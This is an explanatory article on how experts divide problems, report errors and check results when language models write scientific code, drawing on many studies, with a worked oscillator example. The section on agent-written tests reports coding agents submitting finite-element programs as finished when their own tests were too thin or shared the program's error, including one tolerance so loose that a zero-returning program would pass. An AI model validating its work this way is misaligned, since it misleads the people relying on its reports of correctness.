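# Expert guidance in programming with language models: dividing the problem, reporting errors and checking results

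## How a domain expert takes part in writing a program with a language model

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text, including program code, in reply to instructions. A biologist or an engineer can describe a calculation to it in ordinary language and have a program within minutes, but the program may not compute the right thing. Scientific code depends on knowledge that a request seldom spells out, such as which equation applies, what units a quantity has, and when a numerical method breaks down. A knowledge gap arises when the model lacks a fact, convention or method that the correct program needs, or does not apply it. Such a gap may not be visible in the finished code.

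A domain expert knows the subject the program is about, but may or may not be a skilled programmer. The expert can divide the problem into steps, report what went wrong, and compare the output with results known to be right. Experts often do all three in one conversation, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which contribution improved the program.

### The working loop

The expert begins by sending the model a request, which may be one sentence or a full specification (a written description of what the program must compute, with its conventions, steps and checks). The model returns code and the expert runs it. If the program fails to compile or crashes, the computer prints an error message, which usually identifies the fault and the line where it occurred. Otherwise the program produces output, such as a number, a table or a plot. The expert reads the message or output and writes a comment,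 and the model revises the code. One such cycle is called a feedback round.

Shue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering beginners in bioinformatics with ChatGPT*, set out this loop as a procedure for students. Before using the chatbot, the student reviews the scientific question, the method and the expected output. The student then drafts a request, gets code from the chatbot and runs it. If there is an error message, the student either passes it to the chatbot or fixes the code by hand, and repeats this until the code runs cleanly. The student then assesses the result and, if it is unexpected, revises the wording of the request. Finally, the student checks the finished code for details that the original request left out.

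The order of these steps matters because a person can find a result unexpected only if they already had an expectation. Anyone who runs a program can copy an error message without one.

### Decomposition, error feedback and reference results

Decomposition means dividing a programming problem into smaller steps that the model can write and the person can check separately. Shue and colleagues used it to write a program that fits circles to images, after a single request describing the whole analysis produced no workable code. They gave ChatGPT a series of increasingly difficult problems, moving from one circle to several, from clean to noisy data, and from analytical to numerical solutions. This led to an algorithm that, according to them, they could not have reached through repeated correction.

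Error feedback is what a person tells the model about a failure, most simply by copying the error message into the conversation. After two rounds of this, Shue and colleagues had a program that built a reasonable evolutionary tree for nine species. They then asked ChatGPT to root the tree, using one species as the outside reference. It wrote calls to functions that do not exist, and after several failed rounds a person had to correct the code.

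An expert's comments can also give the model information that no error message contains. Rahman and Wong (2023), in *How Much Can ChatGPT Really Help Computational Biologists in Programming?*, asked ChatGPT for a volcano plot, a standard chart of differences in gene activity. The code left out the gene names and the logarithm on the vertical axis. After they pointed out both omissions, ChatGPT produced the correct code.

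Checking a program's output by comparison requires a reference result, one known to be right from theory, measurement or a trusted program. Kashefi and Mukerji (2023), in *ChatGPT for Programming Numerical Methods*, asked for a simulation of gas flow with a shock wave, and ChatGPT's code used the shock tube, a standard test problem with an exact solution. They plotted that solution beside the program's output. The general shape agreed, but the shock was in the wrong place. They attributed the discrepancy to the numerical method, but the code printed in their report suggests another likely cause. It updates the velocity of the gas with a formula that the conservation law gives for momentum, which is density times velocity. The comparison revealed an error, but finding its cause would have required checking the parts of the program one at a time.

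### Three kinds of knowledge gap

The simplest gap is a missing fact, usually about an unfamiliar library or language. Companies' internal libraries are largely absent from the public text used to train models, and *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance on code that needs them. A missing fact often produces an error message, because the computer rejects a function that does not exist. Documentation or a short comment can then supply the fact. When ChatGPT gave Rahman and Wong an invented function for the statistical language R, they replied that no such library existed, and it gave correct code using a different library.

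Specialists rarely write down conventions that every colleague already knows, and these omissions cause less obvious problems. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce the analyses in a set of astronomy papers, and this kind of incomplete specification came up repeatedly. The agents could retrieve stated parameters and carry out well-defined procedures, but they were unreliable at recognizing which scattered details mattered for a later step of the analysis. Astronomers acquire that judgement through training and experience, while papers give priority to what is new.

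In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), models frequently made a unit error when writing scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. They gave a projectile's speed as 2000, apparently in metres per second, although the unit setting called for ångströms per picosecond, which made the projectile a hundred times too fast. In larger projects, a change can cause damage far from where it was made. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark built on scientific software projects, reports repairs that look reasonable locally but break a convention that other parts of the code rely on.

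People who write test problems leave conventions out too. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific coding benchmark, lists a laser beam task that did not specify the beam's overall amplitude, although the expected answer assumed a peak value of 1. A valid solution with a different amplitude would have been marked wrong.

Another kind of gap arises when the model applies a standard method to a problem that does not meet the method's conditions. Rahman and Wong give two examples, neither of which contains a programming mistake in the usual sense. They first asked for code to compare five groups of values with a t-test, which is a test for two groups. The code ran the test on all ten pairs of groups, which carries a much higher risk of at least one false alarm than a single test does. They preferred analysis of variance, which compares all the groups together. They also asked for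 code to pick a random position in the human genome. The code picked a chromosome at random and then a position on it, which over-represents the short chromosomes.

These gaps call for different kinds of help. An error message can reveal a missing fact, but a convention has to come from the specification or from someone who knows it. Catching a misplaced default requires a person or a check that can recognize when the standard method fails.

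### Running, passing tests and being correct

A program runs if it reaches the end without an error message. It passes its tests if its output meets the conditions they check. Many of these are unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one part of a program gives the expected output. A program is correct if it computes what the problem requires, including in situations that no test covers. People easily mistake a program that runs for a correct one.

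A silent error is a mistake that lets a program finish and return a wrong result without an error message. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on deliberately obscure programming languages, includes a sample of a generated program that failed both silently and with an error message. Given the numbers 5 and 7, the program returned an unprintable character instead of 12, with no message. Given −3 and 10, it crashed, and the computer reported the exact instruction at fault. Anyone would have noticed the crash, but the wrong character was counted as a failure only because the benchmark included the expected answer.

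*PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce published physics calculations, lists sign mistakes, wrong normalization factors and wrong index conventions among the recurring faults. The code still ran to completion and produced plausible output, so the agent had little indication that anything was wrong.

Tests help only to the extent that they are sound. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs, read the output and revise their own code. They examined 249 programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed an independent evaluation. The programs were for finite element analysis, a method of computing how structures deform and move. In 73.1 percent of cases the agent's own tests covered too few situations, and in 28.5 percent the tests shared an error with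 the program. One agent misread a material parameter and calculated the expected values from the same misreading, so its tests passed, but the program failed four of five independent checks. Another agent's test allowed errors larger than the displacement it was checking, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

Since the sample contains only failures, these percentages do not give the share of all agent-written tests that are defective. In addition, language models classified the cases, using a scheme that the researchers developed partly by hand. The individual cases still show clearly that a test oracle is of little use if its answers rest on the same assumptions as the code under test. A test oracle is anything that can automatically check whether an output is right, such as a trusted existing program.

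### A worked example: the frictionless oscillator

Suppose a physicist asks a model for a program that simulates a weight on an ideal, frictionless spring with a frequency of 1 radian per unit of time. The weight's velocity v is the rate of change of its position x, and its acceleration is −x. In suitable units, its energy is E = (x² + v²)/2, which stays constant.

A model might well reply with the explicit Euler method, the most basic procedure for equations of this type. It advances time in short steps of length h and computes each new value from the old ones:

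x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·x

Squaring both lines and adding them gives the new energy. The terms containing x·v cancel, which leaves

x_new² + v_new² = (1 + h²)·(x² + v²).

With h = 0.1, every step multiplies the energy by 1.01. A run of 1,000 steps covers about sixteen oscillations and multiplies the energy by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so the swings grow roughly 145-fold. No error message appears, because every operation is valid arithmetic. A unit test that compares one step with the Euler formulas would also pass, because the code follows them exactly. The knowledge gap is the use of a textbook default method on a problem it doesn't suit.

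The physicist knows that energy should be conserved, so a plot showing that it grows reveals the fault before anyone reads the code. This check compares the program's output with a reference result, in this case one from theory. Telling the model that the energy grows is error feedback, and it is more informative than anything the computer printed. There are still several possible causes, including a wrong sign in the force, a mistake in the energy formula and an unsuitable method.

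The physicist separates them by asking for two functions, one that advances the motion by a single step (the integrator) and one that calculates the energy from x and v. To test the energy function alone, the physicist gives it the exact solution, x = cos t and v = −sin t, for which it should return 0.5 at every time t. If it does, the energy function is correct. The physicist then runs the integrator for one step from x = 1 and v = 0. The result is x = 1 and v = −0.1, as the Euler formulas prescribe, and the energy rises from 0.5 to 0.505. The fault is therefore in the integrator, specifically in the choice of method, because the code implements that method correctly.

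A symplectic method repairs it. Such methods preserve a geometric property of frictionless motion, and in this example the energy error stays within fixed limits. The simplest version updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to move the position:

v_new = v − h·x

x_new = x + h·v_new

This tiny change to the code keeps the quantity x² + v² − h·x·v constant, apart from rounding. For h = 0.1 and the same starting point, the energy therefore stays between about 95 and 105 percent of its initial value however long the program runs.

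| Steps | Energy relative to the start, explicit Euler | Energy relative to the start, symplectic method |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.010 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 1.105 | 0.958 |
| 100 | 2.705 | 0.956 |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | 1.043 |

After one step, the energy is off by 1 percent in both the faulty program and the repaired one. A test that required constant energy from each step to the next would reject both, so the physicist has to ask for a check that the energy does not keep growing over many oscillations.

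A program can pass that check and still have some error in position. After 1,000 steps the exact position is 0.86, while the explicit Euler program gives about 94 and the symplectic program 0.91. Whether the symplectic program's error of 0.05 is acceptable depends on what the program is for, and a shorter time step would reduce it. Explicit Euler remains a poor choice even with steps a tenth as long, because the energy still grows 2.7-fold over the same period.

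### From pasted error messages to coding agents

In the 2023 studies by Kashefi and Mukerji and by Shue and colleagues, the chatbot saw an error message only if a person passed it on. Kashefi and Mukerji ran ChatGPT's programs themselves. One for the diffusion equation stopped with the message "Singular matrix", and one for flow in a closed cavity stopped because two arrays had incompatible sizes. They reported both failures without returning the messages to ChatGPT for repair, so their examples cannot show what a round of feedback would have achieved. Shue and colleagues did return the messages. Their case studies show that this feedback loop can work, but not how much a person's guidance adds. Experienced researchers carried out most of the case studies, and Shue and colleagues themselves called for controlled classroom experiments.

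Software can return error reports to the model in place of a person. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) contrasts manual dialogue, which most of its case studies used, with an automated loop in which a program runs the code, captures the error report and inserts it into the model's input. Coding agents work in much the same way, and automated tests can measure how much the returned messages help when no person is involved. Such a loop is worst at handling silent errors, which produce no error report. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), a study of generated programs for quantum problems, suggests that as models improve, the main difficulty shifts from getting code to run to making it scientifically correct.

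The expert's role shifts towards planning the work and judging the results. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, with an example from fusion research. They had a coding agent implement a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, escapes from an irradiated ceramic. The agent left out a term for the disappearance of defects that trap tritium, repeating an ambiguity in the original paper, so the program overestimated the trapped tritium. Automated checks alone did not catch the omission, and the team found it through human review and extensive testing.

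A domain expert can make some of these judgements before any code exists. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, built a system for particle physics that picks out at most three ambiguous phrases in a request and offers two readings of each. The physicist can settle the meaning before the model writes the program. After the code runs, another part of the system traces how the program calculates each requested quantity, and a further step lists any mismatches with the request so that a person can inspect them.

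## Tests that return error messages to the model without a person

A coding agent receives its error messages from the computer, so the value of an expert's comments depends on how far the model gets without them. Several studies from 2026 measured this by running the feedback loop automatically. People wrote the original requests and the tests but made no comments while the model worked. The studies found that the loop helps less with silent errors than with failures that produce a message.

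### What an error message contains

A compiler or interpreter, the software that translates or executes a program, checks the code against the rules of the programming language and the definitions of the functions that the code calls. Suppose a Python program computes the time a ball takes to fall from a height h, which is √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the code calls a function named "sqroot", which does not exist, the program stops with an error message that gives the line and the name. Changing the name to "sqrt" fixes the error.

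If the code calls the right function but leaves out the 2, it returns 1.43 seconds instead of 2.02 for a height of 20 metres. Python gives no error message, because the code is still valid. A test that reports both numbers would reveal the error but not its location. Someone who knows the formula might notice that the numbers differ by a factor of √2. In a program of several hundred lines, though, a wrong number at the end could come from many mistakes.

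Automatic feedback has the same limitation. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) used four standard messages. If a program failed to compile or crashed, the model received the computer's error text. If it took too long, the model received only a notice that it had timed out. If it ran but printed wrong answers, the model received a message that it had compiled but not passed the unit tests, with a reminder to print only the output. This message did not specify which test had failed or by how much.

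### Small repairs after compiler messages

PROBE is a benchmark of 1,651 problems from programming competitions. Six models wrote five solutions to each problem in each of five programming languages. In one condition, they had two rounds of feedback to correct a failed solution. Feedback raised the share of correct solutions by an average of 5 percentage points. Compilation failures fell by 4 points, timeouts by 2 and crashes by 1, while wrong outputs rose by 1.

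Rust has an especially strict compiler, and an average of 23 percent of the Rust programs did not compile at first. Feedback cut that share by 8 percentage points. The share of tests passed rose by 7 points, but the share with wrong output also rose by 3. These averages do not trace individual programs, but they suggest that some programs that had failed with an error message later gave wrong output with no message.

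The corrections were mostly small and local, such as adding a missing import (the line that makes a library available to the program). Nogueira and colleagues also scored how closely each program resembled correct human solutions, and feedback barely changed those scores. The models revised details but kept their original approach.

The gain depends on the model, and the six tested were weak by late 2026 standards: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model initially had the most compilation failures and gained the most, 8 points in tests passed. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the six, gained 4 points. A model that rarely makes compilation errors has little to gain from compiler messages, so the 5-point average is a poor guide to what newer models would gain.

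### Which failures the loop repairs

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave the model more information after a wrong answer: the failing test case, the expected output and its own output. They used the 32 problems that models had failed most often out of 450 from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Four models from 2024 and 2025 had up to ten attempts at each problem in Python and in Java.

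The table below combines the results for both languages. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more test cases, even if it still failed others.

| Type of failure | Occurrences | Fixed in the next version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not compile | 17 | 88% |
| Crashed while running | 46 | 61% |
| Wrong answer | 1,184 | 34% |
| Too slow | 230 | 20% |
| Used too much memory | 12 | 33% |

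Wrong answers and slow programs made up about 95 percent of failures, so the loop was best at repairing the rarest kinds. The result for crashes is less certain, because models fixed 24 of 29 in Python but only 4 of 17 in Java.

The models also differed greatly in how well they used a failed test case. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Together they improved 56 percent of their wrong answers in the next version. The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, improved 27 percent and often stopped making progress after one or two rounds. Current models mostly resemble the first pair in this respect, so an estimate based on the second pair would understate what automatic feedback can do.

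In one successful repair, o4-mini had to find the lowest cost of making all the numbers in a list equal. Its first program checked too few candidate values and returned 122 for a list where the answer was 118. The second version checked more candidates and passed that test, but failed on another list. The third checked still more and passed every test. Each failed test gave the model a concrete counterexample, and LeetCode has enough test cases to make a lucky pass unlikely. A scientist with only one reference result cannot rely on this process in the same way, because a program can match one number for the wrong reason.

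### Diminishing returns from repeated repair

*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* shows most clearly how repair slows down on scientific problems. Five models wrote programs for quantum computing methods, and an established conventional program calculated the reference result for each task. The problems came in five families of four variants each. Each model had ten separate runs per variant under each of two kinds of feedback, with up to ten attempts per run.

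The percentages below are the shares of runs that had produced a correct program by the first, fifth and tenth attempts, averaged over the models and both kinds of feedback.

| Problem | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest energy of a chain of magnetic spins | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88.0% |
| Dividing a network so as to cut the most connections | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29.0% |
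| Evolution over time of a simplified particle physics model | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Lowest energy of strongly interacting electrons | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The average success rate across the five families rose from 14 percent to 38 percent by the fifth attempt and to 44 percent by the tenth. Later attempts added more than earlier ones only on the electron problem, where success was so rare that the difference means little.

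The figures in the bottom rows are low even though the models had a good deal of expert help at the start and then received error messages. The requests specified the physics, the required software versions and the output format. For the most complex problems, they could also include precise instructions for each step.

Some slowing is inevitable because the models solve the easier cases first, leaving the harder ones. A model can also keep using an unsuitable approach. Zhang and Kothari describe a problem on which DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row, even though every message it received included a request for a faster algorithm. Nine of the ten versions passed 99.56 percent of the test cases.

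### Feedback or just another try?

Repeated attempts can help even when the feedback is useless, since a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose every attempt at the magnetic spin problem had the same 29.5 percent chance of success as the first, and the model learned nothing in between. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.295)⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The loop reached 78.5 percent. For the network problem, the same calculation gives 77 percent, against 80.3 percent for the loop. The calculation overstates the benefit of blind retrying, because repetition helps less on average when some models and variants have much lower chances than others. Still, it shows that the rise in the table doesn't measure what the messages contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison group in which the model starts again the same number of times without seeing any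 message.

Zhang and Kothari's results have the same weakness, and the way they chose their problems makes it worse. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems in the initial screening, then solved 69 percent within ten attempts under the settings they adopted afterward. Because they had picked the problems on which models failed most often, some of that improvement would probably have occurred on a fresh attempt anyway.

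PROBE allows a rough comparison between generating several solutions and revising one with feedback. Without any feedback, generating five independent solutions instead of one typically raised the chance of getting at least one correct solution by up to 12 percentage points. Two feedback rounds added 5 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because five solutions take more generations than an original and two revisions. It still suggests a demanding baseline for experiments in which people write the feedback. Their comments should improve the program more than the same number of automatic retries would.

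### Giving the model the right number

The quantum study also tested whether a reference result helps the model repair its program. One version of the loop returned only the program's own output to the model, either an error message or a wrong number. The other version also gave the model the correct number. The difference in success was never statistically significant.

One plausible reason is that the correct number shows the size of the error but not its cause. A physicist can use the same number to find the cause by testing parts of the program separately, as in the oscillator example, but this loop did not require the model to do so.

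The paper is too optimistic in concluding that developers without a reference result may still get correct programs from a few rounds of execution feedback. In both versions, software compared the program's answer with the reference result and continued the loop until they matched. Even a model that was never shown the correct number therefore received a signal that its answer was wrong. Without a reference result, the loop would have stopped once a program ran and printed a plausible number.

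The kind of failure varied with the strength of the model. GPT-5.2, the best of the five, failed 43 times on the hydrogen molecule, and 39 of those failures were silent, meaning the program ran but gave wrong numbers. Wrong numbers also made up 71 percent of GPT-5.2's failures on the particle physics model. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed every attempt at that problem, and 93 percent of its failures came from invalid code, largely because it mixed explanations into replies that should have contained only a program. On the electron problem, however, three quarters of GPT-5.2's failures were programs that exceeded a 50-minute limit.

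### Scripts that parse, run and are right

A single score doesn't distinguish a program that crashes from one that returns a wrong result. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* separates the two by putting scripts for LAMMPS, the atomic simulation program, through a series of checks. A parser first tests whether the script follows the grammar of the LAMMPS language. The script then runs for ten time steps, which is enough to expose many crashes without a full simulation. If it fails, the software replaces the description of the forces between atoms with a dummy and tries again, to find out whether that description alone caused the failure. Finally, a checklist covers the physics, including the size of the system, the temperature and the length of the run.

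Eight models wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. No messages went back to the models in this part of the study, so the results describe first drafts. Each row of the table covers 80 scripts, and the scripts that ran include those that needed the dummy forces.

| Task | Parsed | Ran | Right as written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature | 76 | 67 | 58 |
| Heat a nickel crystal until it melts | 69 | 57 | 23 |
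| Fire a niobium projectile at a target | 48 | 13 | 1 |

A loop that returned messages from the parser and the short run could address the losses in the first two columns. It would return no message for the 34 nickel scripts that ran but were not right as written, except those that had needed the dummy forces.

The kinds of mistakes explain the difference. GPT-5.4 repeatedly placed a command before the one that creates the simulation box, which makes LAMMPS stop. Other scripts set the crystal lattice spacing to a placeholder of 1 ångström instead of the metal's actual value. The grammar check accepts this because it is a valid number in the right position. The projectile task requires several such values to agree with one another, because the request gives some distances in nanometres and others in multiples of the lattice spacing.

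On this task, the newer models' scripts ran more often but were not correct more often. Of the 50 projectile scripts from the five models released before 2026, two ran without the dummy forces and one was correct. Of the 30 from the three models released in 2026, nine ran and none was correct. Experts checked the older scripts by hand, but the newer ones were scored with an automatic checklist that may have rejected valid alternatives. The newer models improved substantially on the two easier tasks, where all 20 scripts from Claude Opus 4.7 were correct by the same checklist.

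The researchers then packaged the parser and the short run as a tool for coding agents, along with a guide to common mistakes and how to fix them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted the three tasks once with the tool. An expert judged five of the six scripts correct, including Opus 4.7's projectile simulation. The sixth script, by Sonnet 4.6, passed every automatic check but multiplied by the lattice spacing once too often, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume.

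Returned error messages can explain little of this success, since most first drafts already passed the checks and the agents made few repairs. The guide may have helped. It contained knowledge that specialists had collected beforehand, and benchmarks with checks prepared by scientists can measure this kind of help more directly. Six runs are too few to separate these explanations.

### The failures that remain

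Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave six models 40 statistical analysis tasks using Stata, R and Python. In one condition, the model was a chatbot that only wrote the script, and in another it was an agent that could run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. Success rose from 84 percent for the chatbot to 97 percent for the agent, and most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script.

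Galiani and colleagues call a failure loud if the script does not run or does not return every result. The agent removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones, so most of the remaining failures were silent.

Out of 100 attempts, the chatbot fails about 16 times and the agent about three. If all three of the agent's failures are silent, and the agent has removed half of the silent ones, then roughly six of the chatbot's 16 failures were silent and the other ten produced error messages. The researcher would therefore notice most of the chatbot's failures immediately. The agent fails far less often, but a script that runs without an error gives the researcher almost no help in finding the failures that remain.

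An earlier version of the paper, in which Galiani and colleagues used only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports a larger improvement, from 79 to 97 percent success. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, quote these figures from a column about the benchmark and add that every remaining failure was silent. The six-model version supports only the claim that most remaining failures were silent. Both versions report 97 percent success for the agent and include models from 2026, so this result depends less on outdated systems than the LeetCode and PROBE results do.

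Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, but each additional correct answer was still fairly cheap, at between 2 cents and $1.13 depending on the model. For tasks like these, a person has little reason to copy error messages into a chatbot.

Singh and colleagues give examples of errors that researchers still have to look for in scripts that run to the end. A Stata command for combining two datasets can match the wrong records when identification numbers are not unique. Another command removes duplicate identification numbers by keeping the first record, whether or not it is the right one. In a third case, according to a comment in the code, the analysis allows for similarities between people in the same village, but the calculation does not.

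Human programmers make such mistakes too. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals that found substantive coding errors in 26 of them. Most of the articles (85 percent) were computationally reproducible, but that does not rule out coding errors, because running the same code again repeats them.

Automatic feedback can also come from another language model that reads the work and looks for mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30 percent of the errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July 2026, one model found 99 percent.

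This is strong evidence against assuming that automatic checks will never be able to find silent errors. However, the 99 percent figure applies to papers with a single error each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used a different model to measure how many of the reported errors were genuine. They also measured detection rather than repair. A reviewing model could pass its findings to a coding agent, but the agent would still have to identify the valid findings and correct the analysis without introducing new errors.

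## Experiments in which people wrote the feedback

A model may succeed on a later attempt even without a person's comment, so an experiment that measures the comment's effect has to keep the number of attempts the same and change only the comment. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment. Later studies placed people in longer conversations with a model, which is closer to real work but makes the effect of a single comment harder to isolate.

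### Explaining a fault and repairing it

Olausson and colleagues divided automatic program repair into stages. After a program fails its unit tests, a model receives the error message or an input that produced a wrong output, and explains in a few sentences why the program failed. A model then uses the explanation to rewrite the program.

In the earlier example of the falling ball, the explanation would be that the formula lacks a 2 under the square root, and the repair would be the corrected line. One model usually writes both, often in a single reply. By separating them, the researchers could change who explained the fault without changing the rest of the process.

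GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, gained little from explaining and repairing its own programs. On APPS, a collection of Python problems, ten programs with one repair each had a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Two programs with ten repairs each did slightly worse than 22 independent ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 did better with explanations written by GPT-4 than with its own explanations or with independent attempts, so it could evidently make corrections that it could not work out itself.

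### Programmers' explanations compared with GPT-4's

The researchers then tested whether people could write feedback that helped GPT-4 repair its programs, as GPT-4's feedback had helped GPT-3.5. They recruited 16 participants with programming experience and showed them 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests. For each program, two participants each wrote an explanation of the fault, giving 80 explanations in total, and GPT-4 wrote another 80. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation, which made 2,000 attempts using the participants' explanations and 2,000 using its own.

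The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests. The number of programs at each level follows from the published averages.

| Difficulty of the problem | Programs | With GPT-4's explanations | With people's explanations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Introductory | 28 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Job interview | 6 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 6 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 40 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

People's explanations increased the number of successful repairs from 666 to 1,052, a factor of 1.58, but nearly half of the repairs still failed. These figures count individual repairs rather than programs, and a user who can test several repairs needs only one that works.

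Olausson and colleagues point out that the relative gain grew with difficulty, which suggests that GPT-4's explanations fell further behind people's on harder problems. The evidence is weak, because the fourfold gain on competition problems is the difference between 11 and 44 successful repairs out of 300, all on the same six programs.

The researchers also read all 160 explanations. They judged 32 of GPT-4's to be obviously wrong, compared with seven of the participants'. Seven of the participants' explanations expressed uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did. Participants were slightly more likely to propose a large change, such as a different algorithm (23 explanations, compared with 18 of GPT-4's). Only two of the participants' explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not just copying a solution they had written.

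The paper attributes the participants' greater success to their accuracy, their large-scale suggestions and their willingness to express doubt. Accuracy is the best supported of the three. Among explanations that seemed correct, people and GPT-4 proposed large changes about equally often (29 and 27 percent). The share of explanations that were not obviously wrong was 1.52 times as high for people as for GPT-4, close to the 1.58-fold rise in successful repairs. The match could be partly a coincidence, because a quick reading misses some wrong explanations and a repair can succeed even when the explanation is wrong.

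Each participant wrote roughly five explanations and was asked to spend about an hour on the whole task. This suggests about 12 minutes per explanation, but the researchers did not record actual times, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations were worth the effort. Participants also knew from the start that each program had failed a test, so the experiment measures how well people diagnose a known failure, which is easier than noticing a silent error.

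### Professional programmers in conversation with GPT-4

*Uncovering Effective Steering Strategies in Code-Generating LLMs with Socratic Feedback* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied whole conversations. In August 2023, the researchers had 38 professional programmers at a large technology company guide GPT-4 through recent problems from LeetCode and from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. They encouraged the programmers to act like tutors, giving questions and hints instead of answers, and called this Socratic feedback.

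GPT-4 could run its own code in this study, and the opening request included an instruction to test and revise the program up to five times. The programmers' comments were therefore in addition to automatic repair. GPT-4 solved the problem without help in 29 of 80 conversations. The programmers guided it to a correct solution in 33 of the other 51, or 65 percent, and the successful conversations took about two turns on average.

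That figure probably overestimates what guidance adds, for two reasons. Each participant had to find and study the known solution before the conversation began, which a scientist writing a new program cannot do. There was also no comparison group in which GPT-4 started again without guidance, and it might have solved some of the 33 problems that way.

The researchers sorted the model's errors and the programmers' responses by stage of the work.

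| Stage | What GPT-4 got wrong | How programmers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overlooked or misread a requirement | Repeated or clarified the requirement |
| Planning | Chose a slow or unsuitable approach, or repeated an earlier one | Suggested another approach, listed the steps or went back to an earlier version |
| Writing code | Made a mistake in one part of the program or missed an unusual case | Pointed out the faulty or slow part |
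| Testing | Tested the program against wrong or contradictory answers | Repeated, corrected or added a test |

According to Zhang, Williams and colleagues, guidance was more likely to succeed when it addressed the stage at which the model had gone wrong. In one conversation, the task was to shorten a string by deleting repeated letters. GPT-4 assumed that only one deletion was allowed, which would shorten "aaab" to "aab" instead of "ab". The programmer first suggested a type of algorithm. GPT-4 wrote a new plan using it but still assumed that only one deletion was allowed. The programmer then explained that deletions could be repeated, and GPT-4 produced a program with only minor faults.

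In another conversation, GPT-4 never solved the problem because the programmer did not name the misunderstanding. The task was to split a list of numbers into two groups so that the largest number in the first group was as close as possible to the smallest in the second. The problem defined closeness as the absolute value of the difference, but GPT-4 had overlooked the absolute value sign. For the numbers 1, 3 and 7, the best split is 1 against 3 and 7, with a difference of 2. Without the sign, putting 1 and 3 in the first group looks better, because 3 − 7 is −4 and 1 − 3 is only −2. The programmer kept pointing to the location of the bug without mentioning the sign.

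Hints about planning helped when GPT-4 had no workable approach. One programmer told it to use dynamic programming, a technique that stores the answers to smaller subproblems and reuses them. GPT-4 then wrote a program with a reasonable structure and fixed the remaining mistakes after further hints.

These are selected conversations, and the study gives no success rate for each technique. It suggests, though, that the participants had to find the right stage by trial and error. Eighteen of them based their comments mainly on the latest error and what had worked before, and only one clearly described planning the guidance from the start.

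### Simulated and human help at each stage

*ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 8,320 competition problems, provides a larger comparison of help at four stages: understanding the problem, planning a solution, writing the code and debugging it. Another model, OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote most of the "human" feedback. It played either a student programmer, relying on its own knowledge, or a teacher who also had notes on each problem and correct solutions.

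On problems published after the models' training data ended, the average success rate of 12 models was 23.3 percent without help, 26.4 percent with the simulated student and 32.6 percent with the simulated teacher. Comments on understanding the problem helped least. Comments during code writing helped most but were also the longest, and Yang and colleagues suggest that planning comments may give more benefit for their length.

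This ranking of stages is weak evidence about where a domain expert should help. For a puzzle about placing eight queens on a chessboard, the teacher's coding comment described how to store the board, check for conflicts and recognize a finished solution, which is nearly a complete program in words. Few experts could write such a comment for a program that does not exist yet. Competition problems also state their requirements in full, so there is little to clarify, whereas a scientist's request may leave out the most important convention.

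In the main experiment with people, which covered the debugging stage, five computer science graduate students commented on GPT-4 Turbo's solutions to 300 problems but did not edit the code. Automatic debugging, using compiler messages and comments from o1-mini, first raised the model's success rate from 33 to 38 percent. The students' comments then raised it to 62 percent.

The students were much better at finding faults. Of the faults they reported, 81 percent were real, and they found 71 percent of those present. For automatic debugging the figures were 23 and 40 percent. The researchers also counted the faults that remained after each step:

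| Type of fault | Original programs | After automatic debugging | After students' comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
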